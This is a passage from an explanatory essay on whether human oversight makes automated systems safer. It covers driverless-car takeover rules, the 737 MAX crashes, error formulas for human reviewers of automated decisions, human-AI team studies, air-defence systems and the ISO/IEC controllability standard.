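On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two versions because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that parties to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for one version and will recognise each other's approvals. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the other under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

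The rules require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits and monitor the cars after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. An official involved in the work expected the new rules to take effect in January 2027, although WAM reported a wait of about a month.

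A passenger in a vehicle without a steering wheel cannot take over, however much time they have, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate a fallback that needs no passenger. While negotiators were drafting the rules, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to wording that implied a lower standard for systems without a fallback driver. SAE proposed that systems with and without a fallback driver should both aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules.

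The handover remains under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later proposal under the names of Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. It would require the car to bring itself to a safe state, rather than switch off its automation, if there were too little time for a handover. It would also replace the check that the person is touching the steering wheel with a check that they are physically in a position to drive.

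### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft can't stop and wait for its pilots to take control, but pilots have advantages over a driver reading a newspaper. They are trained for emergencies and sit at the controls beside a colleague. Boeing relied on those advantages when it certified the 737 MAX.

The new model had larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS originally relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down for nearly ten seconds. When the pilot corrected this with the switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

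Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, cut the power to its motor. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years earlier, and had judged the result catastrophic.

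On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died in the crash. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely.

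The NTSB reviewed all three flights in 2019 and found that none of the crews had responded as Boeing assumed. The faulty sensor had also made the control column shake, which signals a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault, so the test pilots faced none of these distractions.

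The Lion Air captain on the fatal flight countered MCAS more than 20 times. He responded quickly and in the right direction, so a test that measured only the time to his first input would have counted this as a successful takeover. But the crew never identified the cause. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

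The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It wanted Boeing to redo any 737 MAX safety assessment that had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time accounting for all the alerts they might face at once. It asked the FAA to apply the same check to other airliners and to develop better ways to test such assumptions, with help from experts in human performance. It also called for standards for cockpit tools that show the crew which failure matters most.

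Boeing redesigned MCAS to rely less on pilots reacting quickly. It now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. Pilots also receive training on it. The crew can now fly the aircraft while they work out what is wrong, instead of having to diagnose the problem quickly and correctly.

### More time or a safe stop?

One remedy is to ask for help earlier. Liang and colleagues write the time a driver receives as

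time budget = takeover time + buffer

where the buffer is for finishing the manoeuvre without haste. In the studies they compared, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the average takeover time left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. They argue that cars should predict how long each driver will need, using cameras, steering sensors and traffic data, and adjust the budget to match.

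More time helps only up to a point, because a driver who gets a request long before seeing any reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. Takeover time is also hardest to predict for unusually slow drivers, for whom the prediction matters most. Using the same log-normal curve as before, covering 99.9% of the older readers instead of 99% would raise the time needed from 10.3 to about 14 seconds. At 130 km/h, that is another 135 metres of road to cover one more driver in about 110, before adding any buffer. If the software detects the problem late, even an accurate prediction can't give the driver more time. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the coming collision with 1.2 seconds left, less than half the average takeover time in Zhang's synthesis.

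The other remedy is to build a system that can reach safety without the driver. This seems better because it doesn't depend on how quickly the slowest driver responds. The driver's response then mostly determines whether the journey continues. But stopping can also be dangerous. Regulation No. 157 lets a car stop in its own lane if it can't safely reach a better place, and a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. A severe failure may also damage the sensors or brakes that the manoeuvre needs.

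A stopping manoeuvre can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after many minor collisions, but anyone who knew that a person was under the car would have left it where it was. Testers need to try a fallback when the system has misclassified what happened, as well as when it correctly requests help.

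### Help from a distance

J3016 distinguishes two ways of helping a driverless taxi remotely. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car from elsewhere. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, such as which side of a fallen tree to pass on, and the car still does the driving. Waymo's remote staff mostly provide remote assistance, responding to requests from the car, which can reject their suggestions.

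A remote driver goes through the same six steps as the woman with the newspaper, but sees the road through cameras and doesn't feel the car move. If the video and the commands together take half a second to travel, a car at 130 km/h covers another 18 metres before it responds. The connection may also fail. Remote driving is therefore a poor fallback for sudden emergencies, although it can be useful for slowly moving a stranded car.

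Remote assistance avoids most of this, because the car can stop or slow down while it waits for a person to judge an unfamiliar situation. But the company needs enough staff for the moments when many cars request help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis requests help once every five hours and each answer takes a minute. That makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps three or four people busy. A company with ten assistants can handle that load, but if a power cut darkens the city's traffic lights and every taxi requests help at the same time, the assistants will need 100 minutes to answer them all.

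During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests to remote staff to confirm that this was right. Waymo said the surge of requests caused delays, which left cars waiting and added to the congestion. It responded partly by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively on their own.

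## Does a human reviewer make automated decisions safer?

A reviewer makes decisions safer if the errors they catch outweigh the errors they add. Suppose a bank's software makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A clerk reviews them all, catches a share d of the wrong ones, and wrongly overrides a share f of the right ones. The number of errors left is

N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

compared with Ne if nobody reviews the decisions. Suppose there are 100,000 payments, and the clerk catches 60% of the software's errors but wrongly overrides one correct decision in 200 (0.5%).

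| | Software wrong 1% of the time | Software wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no reviewer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Software errors the clerk misses | 400 | 40 |
| Correct decisions the clerk overrides | 495 | about 500 |
| Errors left after review | 895 | about 540 |

The clerk reduces errors by about a tenth when the software is wrong 1% of the time, but multiplies them by more than five when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The clerk is equally skilled in both cases, but the better software leaves fewer errors to catch and just as many correct decisions to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

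e > f / (d + f)

which here is about 0.83%. With the better software, a more attentive clerk would hardly help. Even one who caught all 100 errors would still add about 500.

The formula assumes that overriding a wrong decision makes it right. That is true when the only choices are to release or block a payment, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The formula also treats d as constant, although the experiments on complacency suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors as a machine gets more consistent.

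### When some errors matter more

Counting errors treats a stolen payment and a delayed one as equally bad. Suppose instead that every software error releases £500 to a thief, while blocking an honest payment costs £5 in phone calls and annoyance. With the better software, the loss without a reviewer is £50,000. With the clerk, it is

40 × £500 + 500 × £5 = £22,500

So the clerk more than halves the harm, even though the number of errors rises fivefold. With these values of e, d and f, review reduces harm whenever a missed error is more than about eight times as harmful as a false override.

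But at £1 for each three-minute check, having the clerk review 100,000 payments costs £100,000 and prevents £27,500 of harm. That isn't worth the cost for a bank, though it would be if each missed error killed somebody.

If the blocked payments include rent and wages, however, £5 is far too low a figure, and the clerk may be doing more harm than the thieves. A bank that counts only fraud will not notice this harm, because by that measure the best clerk would block every payment.

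### How well people and AI perform together

Experiments can show whether people's corrections outweigh the errors they add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the pooled results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

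Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both, by 0.46, where people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one team's experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same screen and the same pool of participants.

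| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate, e, was 27% in both tasks. On hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. On birds, they raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63%), even if they introduced none. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That supports Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

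The earlier experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. To study generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the statistics. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also allowed a comparison with AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

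An automated review could repeat the same misreading across hundreds of papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different family checked another 30. That model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading, and found no incorrect figures in the statistics it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these checks were small. But the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, because it matches the 2024 result on an almost entirely different set of studies.

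On average, people make better decisions with AI than without it, but worse decisions than AI alone. The first comparison matters to a hospital that will keep its doctors in any case, and the second to a bank deciding whether to keep a reviewer. Neither average can show whether a reviewer prevents rare disasters. A reviewer who makes ten trivial decisions worse but stops one catastrophe would count as a failure in most of these experiments.

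### What the reviewer knows that the machine doesn't

Reviewers have caught serious errors when they had information the machine lacked or ignored. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had been showing staff the wrong risk scores for some families. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

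*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a more famous case from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983, a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense for the United States to start a war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

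Petrov's reasoning did not depend on the satellites, so their error did not mislead him. A clerk who sees only a fraud score has no independent basis for checking it, however diligent the clerk is.

### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

Discrimination is harder to catch than a false missile warning because a single discriminatory decision rarely looks wrong on its own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment on this problem at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

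They first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which players could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

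The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair models removed this preference, while the generic models turned it into a preference for men and led the professionals to discriminate against Italians. The fair models did not remove bias based on nationality.

However, even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Overriding 45% of recommendations would be very helpful if the overridden ones were the bad ones. If the overrides are random, d equals f, and review adds errors whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

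Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and their experiment supports this. But the experiment never let the generic model choose alone, so it could not directly measure whether oversight reduced that model's discrimination. People disregarded the model so often that they probably reduced its discrimination while adding some of their own. Their stated preferences for men or women, or for one nationality, influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

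In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously and giving reviewers data on their own decisions. Monitoring outcomes seems the most promising, because it would show patterns across 10,000 decisions that no reviewer could see in 12.

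### Blame without control

Governments often require human oversight of algorithms without checking that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require it and argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the protection these policies call for. Officials who assume that people can provide it will feel safe adopting a faulty algorithm, and they and the vendor can blame the reviewer when it causes harm. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit it to public review, before adopting the algorithm.

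The hotline staff in Allegheny County are an exception to Green's pessimism about reviewers. Their example also supports his call for evidence, because nobody could have told from the policy alone that oversight would work there and fail elsewhere.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human reviewer can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that airline pilots face this risk because they remain legally responsible for the aircraft while software controls almost everything it does.

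John Naughton, a columnist for the Observer, applies the idea to the operators of Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. According to Scharre, a repair tag covered the light that would have shown them that a cooling valve was closed, and the light for another valve had failed. Some 2,000 alarms divided their attention. They took eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the other was stuck open. Scharre thinks it is wrong to call their mistaken actions human error, because they used the best information they had.

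Naughton also includes the Uber operator in Tempe, who is a harder case because she chose to watch television. But Uber made the decisions about braking and staffing, and prosecutors declined in 2019 to charge the company. Punishing the operator for her own conduct does not change Uber's decisions.

Blaming the reviewer can leave the system unsafe. If a clerk releases a thief's payment, the bank can ask whether another trained clerk with the same screen and the same three minutes would have released it too. If so, dismissing the clerk will not prevent the next theft, and may lead managers to believe they have solved the problem.

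### Changing how people review

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people. Making participants decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than simply adding explanations did, but participants disliked the designs that reduced it most.

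In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but found the advice less useful. Answering first raises both d and f in the formula, so it could help a great deal when the software errs often but do harm when errors are rare.

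The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the machine's answer helps. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger improvement over people alone when the AI gave an explanation, though experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

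**Reviewing the doubtful cases.** A bank can also send clerks only the payments most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software errs 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest tenth of payments contains 80 of its 100 errors. With the same clerks and the same costs as before, the daily figures are:

| | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts that get through | 100 | 40 | 52 |
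| Honest payments wrongly blocked | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Cost of these errors | £50,000 | £22,500 | £26,250 |
| Clerks' wages | £0 | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| Total cost | £50,000 | £122,500 | £36,250 |

Selective review prevents nearly as much harm as full review for a tenth of the wages, and it is the only kind of review here that pays for itself. It fails when the software is confidently wrong, like the image classifier that mistook huskies in the snow for wolves, so the bank also needs to check a random sample of the low-risk payments.

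A large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening supports the approach. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to normal screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from directing the second reading and how much came from the marks. A person still looked at every scan, so the result doesn't show that hospitals could leave the low-risk ones to the software.

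Concentrating the errors may also make them easier to spot. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe found that much of the change was in people's willingness to say a target was there, so fewer misses came with more false alarms.

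**Limiting the workload.** At three minutes each, reviewing 100,000 payments a day would take 625 clerks working eight hours each. If the bank hires only 100, each payment gets less than 30 seconds. Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases to 16 in 60 at the faster speed. The size of the effect is uncertain with only five radiologists, but a bank should not assume that a catch rate measured at three minutes per payment will hold at 30 seconds.

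Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Practice without automation should therefore include judgement as well as manual skills. Clerks could spend an hour a week deciding old cases whose outcome the bank already knows. This would cost £20 a week per clerk and put no customer at risk.

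**Authority to refuse.** A clerk who notices 60% of the errors but may stop only half of those payments has a d of 30%. In a paper on human oversight, the EDPS (2025) examines the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Formal authority is not enough if stopping payments puts a clerk behind on a quota, or if the clerk expects the kind of response Colleen Taylor got when she reported Robodebt's fault. Expecting to answer for accuracy can help. Linda Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that students who had to account for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid than students who did not.

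Another option is to give people and software different parts of the job, rather than having one check the other. At the bank, the software might look for unusual patterns while a clerk phones the customer. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had divided the work like this, too few to draw a conclusion. By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations that divided the work did better against both people alone and the better of people and AI. They describe the finding as exploratory.

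### Measuring the reviewer with seeded errors

These remedies are of little use to a bank that doesn't know its own d. Real errors are too rare for the bank to measure d quickly. A clerk who meets one every 50 hours would take about 3,000 hours to meet 60, well over a year of full-time work.

The bank can instead plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the clerk catches. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and alerts the screener if they miss it.

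Suppose a clerk catches all 60 seeded errors. If the clerk's true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or less than one in 20. The test therefore supports a miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. It does not show that the clerk never misses anything. A single miss in 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%, and to support a miss rate below 1% the clerk would have to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row.

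Checking 60 payments takes three hours, so the test costs about £60 in wages, plus the work of inventing convincing errors. The bank also has to make sure that no real money moves if the clerk releases a seeded payment. The result applies only to errors like the seeded ones, so a clerk who catches 60 copies of last year's frauds may still miss this year's. If the bank spreads the 60 errors across 60 clerks, it measures how well the average clerk does and could overlook a very poor one. Planting too many errors would make them more common than they really are, which Wolfe's results suggest would overstate how well the clerk catches them in normal work.

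The loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from artificial failures matters because a suspicious clerk may override more correct decisions. The bank should therefore measure f too, by following up the payments that the clerk blocks and counting how many were honest. A clerk who wrongly overrides one payment in 200 does so about once every ten hours, which is often enough to measure without seeding. Measuring f matters more when the software makes few errors. With an error rate of 0.1%, raising d from 60% to 95% would cut the total from about 540 errors to 505, while halving f instead would cut it to 290.

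### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show that organisations can set up the same job differently. The Army uses Patriot to protect bases and cities, and the Navy uses Aegis to protect ships. Both systems detect and identify aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without a person approving each shot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what it engaged.

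During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March it misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator authorised the shot, which killed both crew members. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that they could check targets again before firing. On 2 April a unit falsely detected a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the unit was in automatic mode and fired at once. The interceptor hit an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

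A human was in the loop when the Tornado crew died, and the F-18 pilot died after commanders added a safeguard that an officer misunderstood. An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer, but Hawley thought it was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Their training had consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army's culture was to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

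The two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a share Army investigators called unacceptable. But Scharre notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 Patriot batteries, so the error rate per encounter was tiny. As with the bank's payments, even a very low error rate produces errors when there are enough decisions. The Air Force responded by requiring its own approval for every Patriot shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The rule protected friendly pilots, but it made people much more likely to wrongly override a correct warning.

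The Navy gives Aegis crews more say over the automation before a battle. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how crews write "doctrine statements", rules that specify which objects the system may engage, such as those above a certain speed on a certain course. Each rule also sets how much the system does by itself. Crews test the rules beforehand and switch them on or off as the threat changes, and a separate key physically prevents the missiles from launching. Operators therefore help define the automatic behaviour they later supervise, which should make that behaviour easier to predict.

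Aegis's record does not show that it is safe. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. There is also no controlled comparison of Aegis and Patriot, and a ship at sea often operates under less crowded skies than a Patriot battery beside an air base.

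The Navy's method also depends on rules that people can read. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that both Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then instructions, so engineers can trace why an input led to an action. A crew can study such a rule and see that it would also match a fast airliner on the wrong course. If the targeting software had learned its rules from data, the crew could discover this only by testing the software on that kind of case.

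## How do standards bodies define the ability to take back control?

The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" could command them but did not know what the order would make them do. Standards bodies have tried to specify what a system must provide so that a person can tell what it is doing and change its behaviour. The broadest attempt comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that run a joint committee on AI.

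ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989, provides the vocabulary for the committee's other documents. It defines controllability as a property of an AI system "that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". This wording is taken from *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online collection of terms from AI standards, because the free preview of the paid standard ends before the entry. The external agent can be another machine, such as a program that blocks payments once the day's total reaches a cap. The definition describes the system and not the organisation around it, so a bank's fraud software is controllable if it has a working stop switch, even if nobody is on duty to press it.

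The same vocabulary reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is only "automated". By these definitions a driverless taxi is automated, because it cannot change its own goal or domain of use, although most people call it autonomous. CEN, the European standards organisation, approved ISO/IEC 22989 without changes in June 2023, which obliged the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt it.

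### Two conditions

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, develops the definition into something engineers can design and test. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- it can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it;
- it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which change its state.

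Knight Capital's trading router failed the condition that a system show its state, because staff could not tell which code was sending the orders. Robodebt arguably met both conditions. Officials knew how the software calculated debts and could have stopped it, but for years they didn't. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but the Robodebt case shows that controllability alone does not ensure oversight.

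ISO/IEC sells the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the definitions, the description of system states and the start of the clause on control. Only the headings of the later clauses, on transfer, cost, uncertainty and testing, are public, along with a summary in the introduction. An imaginary warehouse robot can illustrate those headings, but its design details do not come from the document.

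### Handing over a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries 300 kg shelves around a warehouse at up to 2 metres a second. A fallen box blocks an aisle, and the robot's software can't identify it. An operator in another building could steer the robot around the box.

The designers first have to decide which states the robot can be in. TS 8200 recommends that each state be meaningful for the robot's task, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. Four states might be enough for this robot.

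| State | What the robot does | Who can steer | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Follows its planned route | The robot's software | It meets something it can't identify |
| Waiting | Stands still with its brakes on | Nobody | An operator takes over, or a worker clears the aisle |
| Remote | Moves slowly on command | One operator | The operator hands back control, or the connection fails |
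| Locked | Stands still and ignores driving commands | Nobody | A worker beside the robot resets it |

A controller can learn a system's state by requesting values from it, receiving its signals, or watching what it physically does. The remote operator needs all three. Live video shows the aisle, but not that the shelf has come loose from its latch or that the picture is two seconds old. The screen should also show the robot's speed, position, brake state and reason for stopping. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists similar needs for remote control in general: a qualified operator, a two-way link and monitoring information.

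TS 8200 separates being safe from working properly. The waiting robot is safe but delivers nothing, while one that delivers on time with a loose shelf is working but unsafe. An uncertain state counts as unsafe, so if the robot can't detect whether the shelf is latched, its designers should treat the shelf as loose.

TS 8200's example of a safe failure is less convincing. Credit software wrongly blocks an application because it mispredicted the applicant's ability to repay, and TS 8200 says this failure does not mean the system has entered an unsafe state. The error loses the lender a customer and may also lose the applicant a home. TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, so whether the failure is safe depends on whose unwanted consequences the designers count.

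Designers can't list every state of a system whose software learns from data. TS 8200 acknowledges this for deep learning, where designers can't determine every possible output in advance. The warehouse can't predict everything the robot's vision software might misclassify as a box, but it can ensure that the robot ends up in one of the four states in the table, whatever the software outputs.

### Moving from one state to another

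A controller can command a change of state, the system can start one itself, or an outside event can force one. TS 8200 distinguishes necessary conditions from sufficient ones. An operator's acceptance should be necessary for remote driving but not sufficient, because the robot must also be standing still and have a working connection. Pressing the stop button on the robot should be sufficient regardless of other conditions. If designers confuse these conditions, an operator may press "accept" and wrongly assume that they now control the robot.

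The change can have two parts. In the launching part, the system performs internal operations, such as releasing the robot's brakes. An adaptation period may follow while the system adjusts to its surroundings. TS 8200 gives the example of a vehicle whose stability system keeps adjusting as the vehicle speeds up. The robot's tall shelf may sway when the operator first starts the robot moving, so a test that records only whether the robot entered the remote state could miss the most dangerous few seconds.

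### Who takes control, and when

TS 8200 defines a controller as an *authorised* human or other external agent. At the warehouse, the robot may request help, and a remote operator or shift manager may take control without being asked. A worker standing beside the robot can stop it but can't steer it.

The document defines a control point as a part of the interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. A span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. The remote operator's span includes the steering and brakes but not the setting that fixes the robot's top speed.

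A control transfer has two halves: one controller releases a set of control points, and another takes them over. It does not in itself apply any control, so the robot shouldn't move merely because an operator has accepted. The riskiest moment comes between the halves, when nobody may be steering, or two people may be. A safe sequence could run as follows:

1. The robot stops, applies its brakes and sends a request with live video.
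2. An operator accepts, and the system locks out the other operators.
3. The operator marks the box on the screen, which shows that they have looked at the right picture.
4. The robot confirms that the operator has the steering, and still doesn't move.
5. The operator drives it around the box.
6. The robot confirms that it knows where it is, and its software takes back the steering.

The robot waits until the fourth step. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation", a term borrowed from computing, as one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. The fourth step should be atomic, so that the operator never controls the steering without also controlling the brakes.

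### What a transfer costs

TS 8200 counts the resources that control uses, such as time, energy and space, and its effects on the surroundings. It counts these separately for controlling a system and for transferring control. Suppose an operator needs 40 seconds to notice a robot's request and understand the scene, 60 seconds to drive it around a box, and 10 seconds to hand control back. The two transfers take 50 seconds and the control takes 60. If four other robots wait behind it in a narrow aisle for the full 110 seconds, the five robots together use up more than nine minutes of robot time.

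A robot will ask for help too often if its designer counts only the operator's wages, and it may push past obstacles it should leave alone if the designer counts only the queue. The introduction to TS 8200 describes an ideal transfer of control as one within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity, but gives no figure for any of them.

### Uncertainty and failed transfers

During a transfer of control, the robot may have no confirmation that the operator received its last message, and the operator may not know whether the video has frozen. A clock in the corner of the video would let the operator see that the picture has frozen. The robot and the operator's console can also exchange a short message several times a second, so that each can detect a failed connection when the messages stop.

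When a change of state fails, TS 8200 allows the system to return to its original state and then either retry or stay there. That works for the robot because it was standing still when it requested a transfer. If it had been driving towards the box, returning to its original state would have meant driving on. Designers therefore have to make the system enter a state it can safely remain in before it requests a transfer.

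The connection could also fail while the operator is steering. If the robot notices the silence after 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the distance it travels at full speed is

2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.6 metres

At half a metre a second, the distance is less than 30 centimetres, which is a good reason to make the robot drive slowly whenever an operator is steering it.

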